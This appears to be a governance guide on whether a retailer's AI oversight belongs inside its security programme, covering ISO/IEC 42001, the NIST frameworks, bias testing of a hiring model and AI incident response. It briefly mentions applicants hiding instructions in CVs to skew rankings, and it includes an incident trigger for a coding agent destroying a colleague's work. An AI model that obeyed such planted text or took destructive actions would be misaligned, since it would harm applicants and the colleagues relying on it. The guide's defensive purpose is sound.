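Advocates of separation argue that security assessments can overlook harm to people outside the organisation. These assessments tend to measure the organisation's own losses from an incident, and Sinha and colleagues observe that traditional cyber red teams, who simulate attackers, concentrate on such losses. Suppose the screening model selects 30% of men and 21% of women, so that 90 in every 1,000 women miss an interview they would have had at the men's rate. This happens in every hiring round, so the likelihood is 5. If nobody complains, an assessor may rate the consequences for the retailer at 1. Multiplying the two gives a score of 5, which is below the retailer's threshold for treatment. If the assessor also counted the harm to applicants, the consequences might be 4 and the score 20.

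Security staff can fairly reply that they have always protected outsiders. A stolen CV hurts the applicant more than the retailer, and data protection law already makes companies take account of that. This suggests a simple remedy, which is to include harm to outsiders in the consequences column. Appointing an AI officer would not help if that person also counted only the retailer's losses.

Another argument for separation is that AI harms need statistical evidence, but security teams already use such evidence. A security auditor can often check a single record, such as whether the company closed a former employee's account, while a bias test needs hundreds of applicants and still leaves a range of uncertainty. But security teams also count how many staff click on a fake phishing email and how often a malware detector raises a false alarm, and the formulas for measuring prompt injection are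 the same as those for a chatbot's errors. They do lack a standard for how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

AI governance and security also require different skills. Musser and colleagues caution companies against giving AI work to existing security teams without more training and resources. The shortage of training and resources is evident in *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, a survey of 113 security chiefs by IANS, which sells them research and advice. Two thirds of the respondents' organisations had an AI policy, but 71% had not tested their AI systems at all.

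But a new AI department would have to recruit from the same small pool. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations, nearly 60% named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier to responsible AI. Security teams have already taken on new technology, including cloud services and internet-connected devices. And no single specialist covers all the harms, since an expert in employment law can't necessarily tell whether an answer about refunds is right. The retailer needs several kinds of expert, whichever department employs them.

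The last premise is that the head of security lacks authority over some decisions about AI. Suppose the marketing department wants the chatbot to offer goodwill payments only to customers who seem likely to complain in public, and the lawyers confirm that this is legal. The plan leaks no data and nobody exceeds their permissions, so the head of security has no grounds to refuse it.

Security chiefs may also lack the rank to reject an AI system. IANS's *State of the CISO* (2026), which draws on 662 security chiefs, found that 64% report into IT and 11% to the chief executive, according to CSO Online's *It’s time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026). A security chief who objected to an AI system might therefore have to overrule the manager who bought it. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that security chiefs could be blamed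 for AI incidents they had no power to prevent.

One objection to separating AI governance from security is that a board can give authority to anyone, including the security chief. A new AI officer would also have only the power over marketing that the board granted. IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) makes the case for giving AI governance to the security chief, who combines technical depth, experience of managing risk and a view across departments.

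The objection to this premise is weaker than the objections to the others, because knowing how attackers work gives nobody special standing to decide how the company should treat its customers. The decision may also cost money, so whoever makes it needs enough authority to turn down revenue. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 industry professionals, six of whom described a conflict between fairness and profit.

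### The case for one programme

Security and AI governance need much of the same information. Both need a complete list of AI systems, including the free chatbot that two recruiters were using. If each team keeps its own list, one will sooner or later miss a system that the other has found. Both also need to know when a supplier changes a model, and a single contract clause requiring the supplier to give notice can let both teams know when to run their tests. Security staff search the chatbot's log for attacks, and governance staff sample answers from it. Both teams also rely on the limits on the coding agent's account.

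Two systems can also mean two audits. In the same quarter, two auditors might each ask the recruitment team who can change the screening model, who approved the last change and how the company vetted the supplier. But ISO's common structure lets a company combine such audits, so the duplication is more a reason not to run the two systems independently than a reason not to have two.

Gaps in responsibility between teams are harder to avoid. When an applicant hides instructions in a CV, the security team may treat the distorted ranking as recruitment's problem, while recruitment considers it an attack for security to handle. Ten of the 15 people whom McCormack and colleagues interviewed described departments working in silos, and ten wanted clearer responsibilities. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own contacts, and all were based in Ireland or the UK, so the proportions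 may not hold elsewhere, but the complaint is common.

A good security programme may also reduce some AI incidents by itself. Kroll (2026) reports that 89% of organisations with very low cyber maturity had experienced a security incident involving AI, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity. Kroll sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. The figures also cover only security incidents, so they don't measure how often mature organisations treat applicants unfairly.

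Merging the two programmes has a cost, because fairness then competes with security for money and attention. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the McKinsey survey, suggests how that competition might go:

| AI risk | Organisations that consider it relevant | Organisations actively reducing it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% |

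The share working on fairness fell from 29% the year before. The survey covers companies with every kind of structure, so it doesn't show that joint programmes neglect fairness more than others do. Still, if the retailer merges AI governance with security, it should give the fairness work its own deadline and budget.

### What security researchers have proposed

People who favour a single programme are most likely to cite Musser and colleagues' report. Published in April 2023, it records a workshop held in July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, with specialists from industry, universities, law and government. The participants saw no need for separate processes for AI vulnerabilities. Security teams already have shared systems for numbering known vulnerabilities, scoring their severity and warning suppliers before the public hears of them, and the participants thought these were probably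 broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities too. They also preferred to adapt cybersecurity law rather than regulate AI security separately.

The workshop's conclusion applies only to vulnerabilities, which the report defines as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy. A chatbot that gives an honest customer a wrong answer about refunds has no such vulnerability, and neither does a model that marks down applicants over fifty, so the workshop did not decide who should govern bias or error. Several participants said that AI vulnerabilities are in some respects more like algorithmic bias than ordinary software flaws, and the report urges security researchers to consult people who study bias. This supports cooperation between the two fields but doesn't settle who should be in charge.

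Sinha and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about testing. They regard AI red-teaming, in which testers attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, as a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. They cite a literature review in which none of 69 papers on cyber red teams described an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teams did, but none reported scanning or breaking into the ordinary software around the model. A real attacker targets whichever is weaker, the model or the software around it, so each kind of team is likely to miss attacks that the other would find.

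Those who want AI governed separately from security consider AI systems fundamentally different from other software. They want separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI vulnerabilities and separate rewards for people who find them, and they worry that established security procedures would stifle such a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that components that are secure individually can be vulnerable when combined, so someone has to test the whole system.

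That answer is convincing for attacks. But they accept that AI also poses social risks beyond the usual scope of cybersecurity, and they advise red teams to consult outside specialists, such as psychologists when a test covers mental health. It makes sense for the retailer to have one team test both its servers and its defences against hidden text in CVs. A statistician should compare applicants' scores by age, because that work doesn't involve imitating an attacker.

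In an earlier proposal, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) applied three approaches from security to catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models, such as help with bioweapons. The first lists the activities an organisation must carry out, the second assigns safeguards to each stage of a system's life, and the third catalogues attackers' techniques. They compared the first two with the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made in July 2023, and found that the commitments could go further on monitoring after release and responding to incidents.

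Ee and colleagues acknowledge that the catalogue of techniques covers only adversaries. If the retailer used that approach alone, it would still have no entry for older applicants. They recommend starting with the list of activities and basing it on NIST's AI RMF, which covers bias and error as well as attacks. They also want NIST or an industry body to write a catalogue of detailed AI controls, modelled on the roughly 1,000 that NIST publishes for security. Their proposal therefore organises work the way security does while also covering risks outside security.

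### Which arguments support which kind of separation

| Argument | Separate criteria | Separate owner | Separate management system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI often harms outsiders | For | Little bearing | Little bearing |
| The evidence is statistical | For | Little bearing | Little bearing |
| The skills differ | For | Weakly for | Little bearing |
| Security has no authority over lawful but unfair uses | Little bearing | For | Little bearing |
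| Both need the same lists, suppliers and logs | Little bearing | Little bearing | Against |
| Two systems mean two audits | Little bearing | Little bearing | Against, unless combined |
| Problems fall between owners | Little bearing | Against, if roles are vague | Against |

The case for separate criteria is strong, and the arguments for one programme don't contradict it. There is also a good case for giving some decisions, but not all, to someone outside security. The head of security can keep deciding who may open the screening model's files, while someone else decides whether the company should use the model to rank applicants.

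None of the arguments for separation requires a second management system. A company might still want one if it sells AI products and its customers demand a certificate, or if its security management system covers only one department, but neither is true of the retailer.

Many of those who recommend a second system also sell it. Besides the certifier BSI, they include McKinsey and Deloitte, which sell advice on governing AI. Deloitte's view that no single function can manage every AI risk from end to end is reasonable, but it doesn't mean a company needs another set of audits. IANS has the opposite interest, since its customers are security chiefs. Before paying for a second system, the retailer should ask the seller to name a test or decision that the existing system couldn't handle.

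### Who owns AI governance now

Surveys give quite different answers about who owns AI governance. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey of 514 security chiefs by IANS and Artico Search, an executive recruitment firm. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (IAPP, 2025) is based on a survey from spring 2024. IAPP is an association of privacy professionals, and it produced the report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

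| Survey | Sample | Security | Most common other owners | No owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP | Over 670 people in 45 countries and territories | 5% | Privacy 22%, legal and compliance 22% | Not given |
| Stanford HAI, from McKinsey's survey | About 500 organisations | 21% | Risk and compliance 19%, AI governance roles 17% | 5% |
| Hinton, revenue under $1 billion | 249 security chiefs | 26% | Chief information officer 20% | 15% to 19% |
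| Hinton, $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 security chiefs | 11% | Chief information officer 38% | 15% to 19% |
| Hinton, $10 billion or more | 73 security chiefs | 7% | Head of AI 22%, chief information officer 18% | 15% to 19% |

The surveys disagree partly because they use different categories. McKinsey's "information security" includes fraud and privacy, whereas the IAPP counts privacy separately. If the IAPP had combined privacy and security, its figure would have been 27%, closer to McKinsey's 21%. The choice of respondents also matters, since privacy professionals may be more likely to work where privacy runs AI governance. The sample of 73 from the largest companies is too small to show whether heads of AI own governance more often than chief information officers do, but the fall in security's share as companies grow is large enough to take seriously.

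A security chief who governs AI already has the register, the logs and an incident team, but may have no authority over how the company treats people. An AI officer can build expertise across departments, but may also have to promote AI, which makes it awkward to stop a project. A committee can weigh legal, commercial and ethical concerns together, but it may meet only once a month, and each member may assume that someone else is following up. Hinton reports that 21% of the largest companies and 9% of smaller ones have a fully working board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI.

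A business owner, such as the head of recruitment, can recognize a bad decision and switch the system off. But that person also benefits from the time the system saves, so someone else should check its results.

Companies can combine these models. The recruitment company Randstad, one of the IAPP's case studies, has no independent AI governance department. Its legal and data protection department runs AI governance with a small group of employees from across the company, and a steering committee makes the main decisions. A separate board considers ethical questions and can raise them itself. Responsibility moved away from IT partly because the chief technology officer left.

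A smaller version would suit the retailer. The security team could keep the single register, and the heads of recruitment, customer service and engineering could each be responsible for their own systems. A senior manager outside those departments would need the power to stop a lawful use that the company considers unfair. Whoever tests the screening model for bias should not report to the head of recruitment.

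### Whether any study compares results

No published study seems to have compared how much harm AI systems do depending on which team governs them. The IAPP comes closest by comparing how confident people are that their organisation can comply with the EU AI Act. Overall, 52% were at least somewhat confident. The figure was 74% where an ethics and compliance team was in charge, 67% where the privacy team was, and 36% where IT was. The IAPP concludes that ethics and privacy teams are probably the better choice.

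Confidence is poor evidence of results, especially since the survey took place before the Act came into force. The organisations that gave the job to ethics and compliance were also larger, with 43,460 employees on average compared with 24,565 across the sample, so they may simply have had more lawyers. Only 24 organisations had put security in charge, which is too few to judge that model. The IAPP's members would also gain if companies put privacy teams in charge.

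Other surveys compare clear ownership with unclear ownership, but don't address who the owner should be. McKinsey gives companies with clear owners, especially in AI governance, audit or ethics roles, an average maturity score of 2.6 out of 4, compared with 1.8 for companies without one. But governance is one of the five things McKinsey scores, so a clear owner may raise the score without reducing any harm. *80% of Optimistic CISOs Rate Leadership’s AI Risk Understanding* (Naidu, 2026) reports that 74% of security chiefs who were optimistic about managing AI risk had clearly defined ownership, compared with 40% of pessimists. That survey had 113 respondents and measured their outlook.

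A proper comparison would also need an agreed definition of an incident. In McKinsey's survey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, while 76% in Kroll's reported a security incident involving AI within two years. A researcher could avoid this problem by measuring selection rates and wrong answers before and after companies of similar size move AI governance to a different team.

Until someone does that, the retailer can use its own gap table. After six months, it can count how many of the rows rated "none" now have a test and a named owner, and compare them with the security team's rows. If the security team has closed most of its gaps and nobody has yet compared applicants' scores by age, the retailer should give that work a budget that the security team can't spend on anything else.

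## How to add AI governance to an existing management system

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, works well as a list of what a company can add to its existing management system to cover AI, even if the company never wants the certificate. ISO published it in December 2023 with the same clause structure as ISO/IEC 27001.

Three companion standards add detail to ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk, ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to assess the impact of a single AI system, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies. A company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 but not to ISO/IEC 42005, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025).

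### What the retailer keeps, widens and adds

| Part of the system | Change | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Keep | Follows the same procedure, with extra questions about AI |
| Document control | Keep | Files AI records under the existing rules |
| Management review | Keep | Puts AI test results on the agenda |
| Corrective action | Keep | Traces a false refund promise to its cause, as it would a data leak |
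| Scope | Widen | Lists the AI systems covered and whether it builds, supplies or only uses each one |
| Risk criteria | Widen | Scores harm to applicants and customers as well as to itself |
| Competence | Widen | Finds someone who can interpret selection rates and error rates |
| Suppliers | Widen | Requires notice of model changes and facts about training data |
| AI policy | Add | Sets out what the company will and won't use AI for |
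| Impact assessment | Add | Studies how each system may affect people |
| Data quality and origin | Add | Records where data came from and whom it represents |
| Intended use | Add | Limits the screening model to the kinds of job in its tests |
| Information for users | Add | Tells recruiters and applicants what the model does and how to report a problem |

TVS SCS UK, a supply chain company, took a similar approach when it introduced an AI assistant. It mapped the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 to its existing management systems, including one for ISO/IEC 27001, and built on the method it already used to score likelihood and impact. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) lists keeping up with current AI risks as one of the main challenges.

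*Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (Pötsch, 2024) notes that the ISO standards don't clearly define the boundary between security and AI management, so it is less clear than the table suggests. Pötsch compared Germany's national catalogue of security measures with the infrastructure that AI systems need. The existing parts on backups, cloud services and outsourcing could stay in use, but the catalogue lacked four parts, on AI governance, data, models and platforms. Those four mainly concern security, and Pötsch leaves matters such as data quality and transparency to the AI management system. The retailer can probably leave its backup and cloud controls unchanged.

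How much work a clause involves depends on the company's role. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out that developers and users of AI face the same clauses but have to do different work to meet them. A developer's risk assessment concentrates on issues such as biased algorithms, the origin of training data, and drift. The retailer bought its screening model and can't inspect the training data, so it has to get information about the data from the supplier. But only the retailer can measure how the model treats its job applicants.

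### The 38 reference controls

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls in nine groups. The titles below, some shortened, come from NIST's comparison of its AI framework with the final draft of the standard.

| Group | Number | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | 3 | AI policy; alignment with other policies; review of the policy |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Roles and responsibilities; reporting of concerns |
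| Resources | 5 | Documentation of resources; data; tools; computing; people |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Process; documentation; effects on individuals and groups; effects on society |
| Life cycle | 9 | Objectives for responsible development; processes for design and development; requirements; design documentation; verification and validation; deployment; operation and monitoring; technical documentation; event logs |
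| Data | 5 | Data for development; acquisition; quality; origin; preparation |
| Information for others | 4 | Documentation for users; external reporting; communication of incidents; information for interested parties |
| Use | 3 | Processes for responsible use; objectives for responsible use; intended use |
| Third parties | 3 | Allocation of responsibilities; suppliers; customers |

As with ISO/IEC 27001, a company chooses from the list in the annex and explains its choices in a statement of applicability. Teams often treat the annex as a checklist instead, according to Konfirmity, a compliance vendor. For the annex's group on information, NIST released draft templates in July 2026 for documents that describe AI systems to the public.

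None of the 38 control titles mentions bias, accuracy, security or human oversight. NIST's comparison links the evaluation of fairness and bias to only two controls, one on effects on individuals and groups and the other on effects on society. A company could therefore work through the list carefully, write a thin impact assessment, and never compare how its model treats men and women. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a method of scoring AI risk, notes that the standard also has no classification of AI failures. The standard's Annex C lists some sources of risk, such as drift, but the retailer still needs its own table of what can go wrong.

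### An impact assessment of the screening model

An impact assessment is a documented study of how an AI system may affect people inside and outside the organisation. The following example uses invented figures to show what the retailer's assessment of its screening model might look like.

The assessors first list the people the model affects. Last year 4,000 people applied, and 600 of them were over fifty. They also note applicants whose CVs may be unusual, such as parents returning to work. They include recruiters because recruiters see only the CVs the model passes on. If other employers rent the same model, the same applicants may be rejected by all of them, an effect on society that no single employer would notice.

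Next they judge how serious the harm is. Most applicants who are wrongly rejected miss an interview, but someone who is out of work may lose several months' pay.

The retailer can reverse a wrong rejection only while the job is open, and it fills most jobs within three weeks. After that, it can only offer the applicant the next vacancy. Few applicants know that a model rejected them, so few will complain in time. A complaints address is therefore a weak safeguard for hiring, though it may work well for refunds.

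For evidence, the assessors compare selection rates by age, which applicants gave on a separate form. For simplicity, this example assumes everyone answered. The model passed 850 of the 3,400 younger applicants (25%) and 96 of the 600 over fifty (16%). The impact ratio is 0.64 and the z-score is 4.8, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

Qualifications might still explain the difference, so recruiters read 200 rejected CVs from each age group, with names, dates and scores removed. They would have interviewed 30 of the older applicants and 16 of the younger ones. That gives a z-score of 2.2, which is weaker evidence in the same direction. If the older sample is typical, the model rejected about 76 people over fifty last year whom a recruiter would have interviewed.

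The decision depends partly on how much time the alternative would take. Recruiters could read the 3,054 rejected CVs themselves in about 150 hours a year, at three minutes each. That is manageable, so the retailer stops letting the model reject anyone. Recruiters read every CV without seeing its score, and the model keeps scoring in the background until a revised version passes both tests. The retailer also compares the recruiters' choices by age, since people may be no fairer than the model.

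A security risk assessment of the same system would reach a different result:

| | Security risk assessment | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could someone steal, alter or block the CVs or the model? | How do the model's scores affect people? |
| Finding | Theft scores 4 and tampering 5 after treatment | The model passes 16% of older applicants and 25% of younger ones |
| Evidence | Access review, break-in test, signed files | Selection rates, blind reading of rejected CVs |
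| Harm falls on | The retailer, and applicants whose data leaks | Applicants |
| Decision | Accept the remaining risk and keep the model running | Stop automatic rejection |

Both results can be correct but lead to conflicting actions. Promptly deleting rejected CVs reduces the risk of theft but destroys the evidence needed for a blind reading. The retailer could keep a sample of 400 CVs with restricted access until the reading is finished, and delete the rest on schedule.

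ISO/IEC 42001 requires the retailer to consider the result in its risk assessment, so the finding belongs in the existing risk register. It scores 20 once the harm to applicants is counted, but the register doesn't record whether harm can be undone. A wrong refund and a lost job could get the same score even if the retailer can correct only the refund. An extra column for whether the retailer can undo the harm, and by when, would show the difference.

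### The four functions of NIST's AI framework

NIST's AI RMF, which offers no certificate, divides the work into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles, an inventory of AI systems and a way to retire them safely. In Map, the organisation establishes what a system is for, whom it may affect and what could go wrong. In Measure, it tests the system before launch and in use, and records any risk it can't measure. In Manage, it decides whether to go ahead, prioritises the risks and considers alternatives that don't use AI. Govern applies throughout, while the organisation can carry out the other three for each system. In the retailer's impact assessment, listing the affected people was part of Map, comparing selection rates was part of Measure, and stopping automatic rejection was part of Manage.

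The AI RMF pairs fairly easily with the Cybersecurity Framework. Both have a Govern function, so one set of roles and policies can serve both. A single inventory can serve Identify in the security framework and Map in the AI one. When staff have to switch a system off under Manage, they can use procedures from the security functions Respond and Recover. Measure has no real counterpart, because Detect covers attacks and compromises and wouldn't reveal an unfair ranking.

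NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile doesn't fill that gap. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* explains that the profile doesn't replace AI governance frameworks. A company that wants to cover both cybersecurity and AI governance therefore needs the profile and an AI governance framework.

NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces a draft guide to managing cybersecurity, privacy, AI and other technology risks as one portfolio, with comments due by 7 December 2026. Under the draft, organisations would express these risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms" so that executives can compare them. Those terms suit a data breach, but if none of the 76 older applicants complains, their rejection may do the retailer no harm in those terms. The retailer should therefore report harm to outsiders separately.

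### What the revision may do to its use for bias

NIST's page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) lists version 1.0 as "being revised", and NIST appears to have published no new text by early December 2026. NIST reports that the White House's AI Action Plan instructed it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

The instruction doesn't name bias or fairness, so its effect on them depends largely on how broadly NIST interprets it. The passages most likely to change are those that call for demographically diverse teams to help make decisions about AI risk. Version 1.0 also lists fairness, with harmful bias managed, as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, and it calls for organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The retailer will notice little difference if NIST keeps the call for evaluation,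 but if NIST deletes it, a company could follow the revised framework in full without ever testing for bias. Removing references to misinformation should matter less for the chatbot, because a false refund promise is also a failure of validity and reliability, which the instruction doesn't mention.

The retailer should write its fairness test into its own AI policy and record which version of the framework it used. Otherwise, a contract that requires only "alignment with the AI RMF" could require less after the revision, even if the contract's text stays the same. Laws against discrimination apply regardless of NIST's wording.

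### One register for three frameworks

A company that sells in Europe may have to deal with ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU AI Act at once. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* proposes using a single register of controls for all three, and begins with how they differ in scope. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation's processes, the AI RMF to managing risk over a system's life, and the Act to systems according to their purpose and to companies according to their role.

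The paper compares the three frameworks on five layers: purpose, what each governs, how each treats risk, controls, and evidence. It then sorts controls into eight areas, such as data governance, human oversight, and monitoring after release, which should stay the same when deadlines or annexes change. Each control links to its sources and supporting evidence. In the paper's credit-scoring example, one set of bias tests, decision logs, and impact assessments serves all three frameworks. The retailer could likewise record its age comparison once and link it to the ISO control on individuals and groups, NIST's outcome on fairness, and the Act's article on data.

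The legal classification, the measured risk and the organisation's own assessment can draw on the same evidence, but the register should record them separately. The Act classes many recruitment systems as high-risk because of their purpose, even if a company's own tests find little risk. An ISO certificate doesn't establish compliance with the Act.

The scheme is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how much duplicated work it saves. Some of its links also need checking. For human oversight, it cites "Annex A oversight controls", but no control in the annex has that title. NIST's comparison links oversight to the controls on design processes, technical documentation and information for users, so the retailer would have to write its own rule on when a recruiter may overrule the model. The paper acknowledges that all three frameworks deal only partly with agents, so control of the coding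 agent depends on the limits in the retailer's own software.

### What maturity surveys show

Companies seem to find it easier to set up AI governance than to apply it to their systems. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly et al., 2024) surveyed executives at 1,000 large companies in February and March 2024. On a five-level scale, 9% reached the top level for organisational measures, such as policies, risk processes and training. Only 0.8% reached it for operational measures, meaning safeguards on the AI systems themselves, and none reached it for both. The average operational score was around 35 out of 100, and 7% of companies scored zero.

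Part of that gap comes from the scoring. Companies got partial credit for a half-built organisational process, but a safeguard earned them 100 points if it was fully in use and nothing otherwise. Respondents also answered questions about safeguards only for the risks they had called relevant. Of those respondents, 47% called cybersecurity relevant and 29% called fairness relevant, so most companies could have scored well without any safeguard against bias.

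The companies rated themselves, and the survey ended about three months after ISO published ISO/IEC 42001, so it can't show what the standard achieves. BSI cites a 2025 report in which only 13% of companies had a policy to ensure human oversight of AI, which suggests that companies often lack even written policies.

### Whether certified companies have fewer failures

Nobody appears to have compared AI failures at certified and uncertified companies. Accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025, and *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for accountability in AI applications, describes the evidence on adoption as thin. *CORTEX* cites two studies, in logistics and clinical settings, that reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations adopted the standard. These are commercial benefits, but greater customer trust doesn't show that a company's AI makes fewer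 mistakes.

It would be hard to compare certified and uncertified companies fairly. Companies that seek a certificate early may already have been more careful, which would make the standard look more effective than it is. Companies that start looking for failures will also find more of them, which would make it look less effective. For now, I think the case for ISO/IEC 42001 depends on whether its additions lead a company to run tests it would otherwise have skipped.

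### How certification can go wrong

A certificate shows that an auditor examined a company's management process. It doesn't certify that any particular AI system is safe or secure, as Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) point out in *CEDAR-42001*.

Surve and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented maker of mobile robots. They wrote 159 audit questions based on the standard's clauses. The company met the requirement on 143 of them (89.9%), but only 49 of those 143 (34.3%) had strong evidence of monitoring, improvement and coordination across the system. Under different scoring rules, that share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. Because the company is fictional, the figures don't show how common such gaps are. An audit could still be useful, because seven of the company's failures were major ones, which a certifier would normally want corrected before issuing a certificate.

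The retailer could make the same mistake as the robot maker, which left its communication network out of scope even though the network carried the robots' stop commands. The retailer could certify only its management of the chatbot, leave out the screening model, and truthfully advertise a certificate for AI management.

The robot maker had also recorded controls as implemented without evidence that anyone operated them. This is especially likely with impact assessments, since a project team can copy last year's document and change the name of the system. An auditor may still confirm that the document exists and the right person signed it. The retailer can check whether its assessments matter by counting how many led to a condition, a delay or a refusal. If twenty in a row changed nothing, they are probably a formality.

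Finally, nobody was monitoring how well the robots' AI models performed in use. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on verification and validation, but the company chooses its own criteria. Suppose the retailer's only criterion is that the model agrees with recruiters on 85% of CVs. An auditor could confirm that the retailer ran the test and met the target even if the model passed 16% of older applicants and 25% of younger ones.

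Assessing the system itself can cover what the management audit leaves out. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, that takes assessors step by step through a single AI application, covering fairness and reliability as well as security. Such an assessment also goes out of date. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit each year, but a supplier can replace a model between audits.

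The supplier of the screening model may offer its own certificate as proof that the model is fair. The retailer should ask for the certificate's scope, the statement of applicability, and selection rates by age and sex for the version of the model it will use. If the supplier can't provide the rates, the retailer still has no evidence for the row about applicants over fifty.

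## How to detect and report AI failures that are not breaches

When a supplier replaces the model behind the retailer's chatbot, the new model may give dangerous advice from the first hour. The security team would see nothing wrong, because nobody has broken in and every server is running. The retailer needs a way to notice such failures, contain them and decide whom to tell.

### Why security incident response misses them

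Security teams commonly describe incident response as a cycle that NIST published in 2012. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists its four stages as preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. AI failures fit these stages well enough, but security teams' tools for each stage are designed for breaches.

Breach detection relies heavily on alarms for events such as odd logins and altered files. An unfair ranking by an AI model doesn't set off these alarms, because the model produces it the same way as any other ranking. The first sign is usually a complaint, or a statistic that somebody has to calculate. Complaints go to customer service or recruitment, where an employee may apologise, fix the case and close it. Ten employees could each do this without anyone noticing that the complaints have a common cause.

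Eradication normally means removing an intruder or malicious software, but this kind of failure involves neither. Recovery often means restoring a clean copy, which may not exist. If the screening model has marked down older applicants since the retailer bought it, every backup has the same fault. If the retailer rents a model, the supplier may already have withdrawn the previous version.

*SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, criticises existing research for addressing AI incidents with fragmented measures adapted from cybersecurity. It recommends that responders investigate prompts, outputs, retrieved documents, tool permissions and decision-making authority as well as models and data.

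### An adapted procedure

The retailer can keep its incident team and its on-call rota, and add triggers that don't depend on an alarm. The thresholds here are invented:

| Trigger | Who sees it first | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports an injury or loss after following the chatbot's advice | Customer service | One report |
| Customers complain about the same kind of answer | Customer service | Three in a week |
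| The chatbot fails a daily test question about safety or money | Chatbot team | One wrong answer |
| The model selects one group of applicants less often than another | Whoever tests for bias | z-score above 2 or below −2 |
| An agent destroys something a colleague needed | Engineering | One event |

Statistical triggers produce some false alarms. If the retailer compared two groups every week and the model treated them alike, chance alone would trigger an investigation two or three times a year. That is tolerable if the first check takes an hour.

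During triage, the person on duty finds out whether the failure is continuing, how many people it may have affected and whether the retailer can undo the harm. If people are still being hurt and the harm is permanent, the retailer should stop the system before classifying the failure. Someone from the security team should look at every case, because an attacker who alters a help page can cause answers that look like ordinary errors.

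Staff then have to save the evidence, which may disappear sooner than after a breach. They need the customer's question, the answer, the chatbot's instructions, the help pages it retrieved, its settings and the supplier's name for the model version. Somebody also has to suspend the routine deletion of logs. While that version is still running, staff should repeat the question many times, because the answer can vary. If one reply in 20 contains the bad advice, a single repeat has a 95% chance of missing it, but 60 repeats have about a 5% chance.

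Switching the chatbot off stops the harm but leaves 40,000 questions a day unanswered. It may be enough to send only the product safety questions to staff. If these make up 1% of the total, staff would have 400 to answer each day, which at five minutes each takes about 33 hours of work a day. *AI Security Priorities* divides the response to security incidents in a similar way: the company using the AI disables the affected application, while the provider can restrict the system, retrain the model or return to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version works only if that version was sound. *AIR* (2026) proposes building containment and recovery into AI agents themselves, but the retailer should still keep an off switch that the agent doesn't control.

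Security teams seldom have to correct past decisions, but an AI failure may have affected people for months before anyone noticed. The retailer has to search back to the date the system last passed a test. That means checking at most 280,000 chatbot answers if it tests weekly, or about 3.6 million if the last test was three months ago. For the screening model, the impact assessment estimated that 76 applicants over fifty had wrongly missed an interview, but it didn't identify them. To find them, recruiters would have to spend about 25 hours rereading the 504 rejected CVs from that age group, provided nobody had deleted them. The retailer could then offer suitable candidates an interview for the next vacancy.

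The retailer also has to tell the people affected, many of whom don't know an AI system was involved. A useful message explains what went wrong, what the person should do now and how to ask for a human decision. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) argues that corporate denial can prolong harm because it delays the feedback that regulators, courts and the public need.

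### Reporting duties and deadlines

The GDPR and NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors, require a report when an incident compromises data or systems. The EU AI Act requires one when a high-risk AI system has led to harm. California's and New York's laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, require reports of extreme events. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

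| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data | A security breach affecting personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware | Yes |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including online marketplaces | A significant incident affecting data or services | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | Yes, through national laws |
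| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Formally since 2 August 2026, but most high-risk rules start later |
| California | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes |
| New York | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

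In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches, so the retailer should check the current text before it writes the deadline into a procedure.

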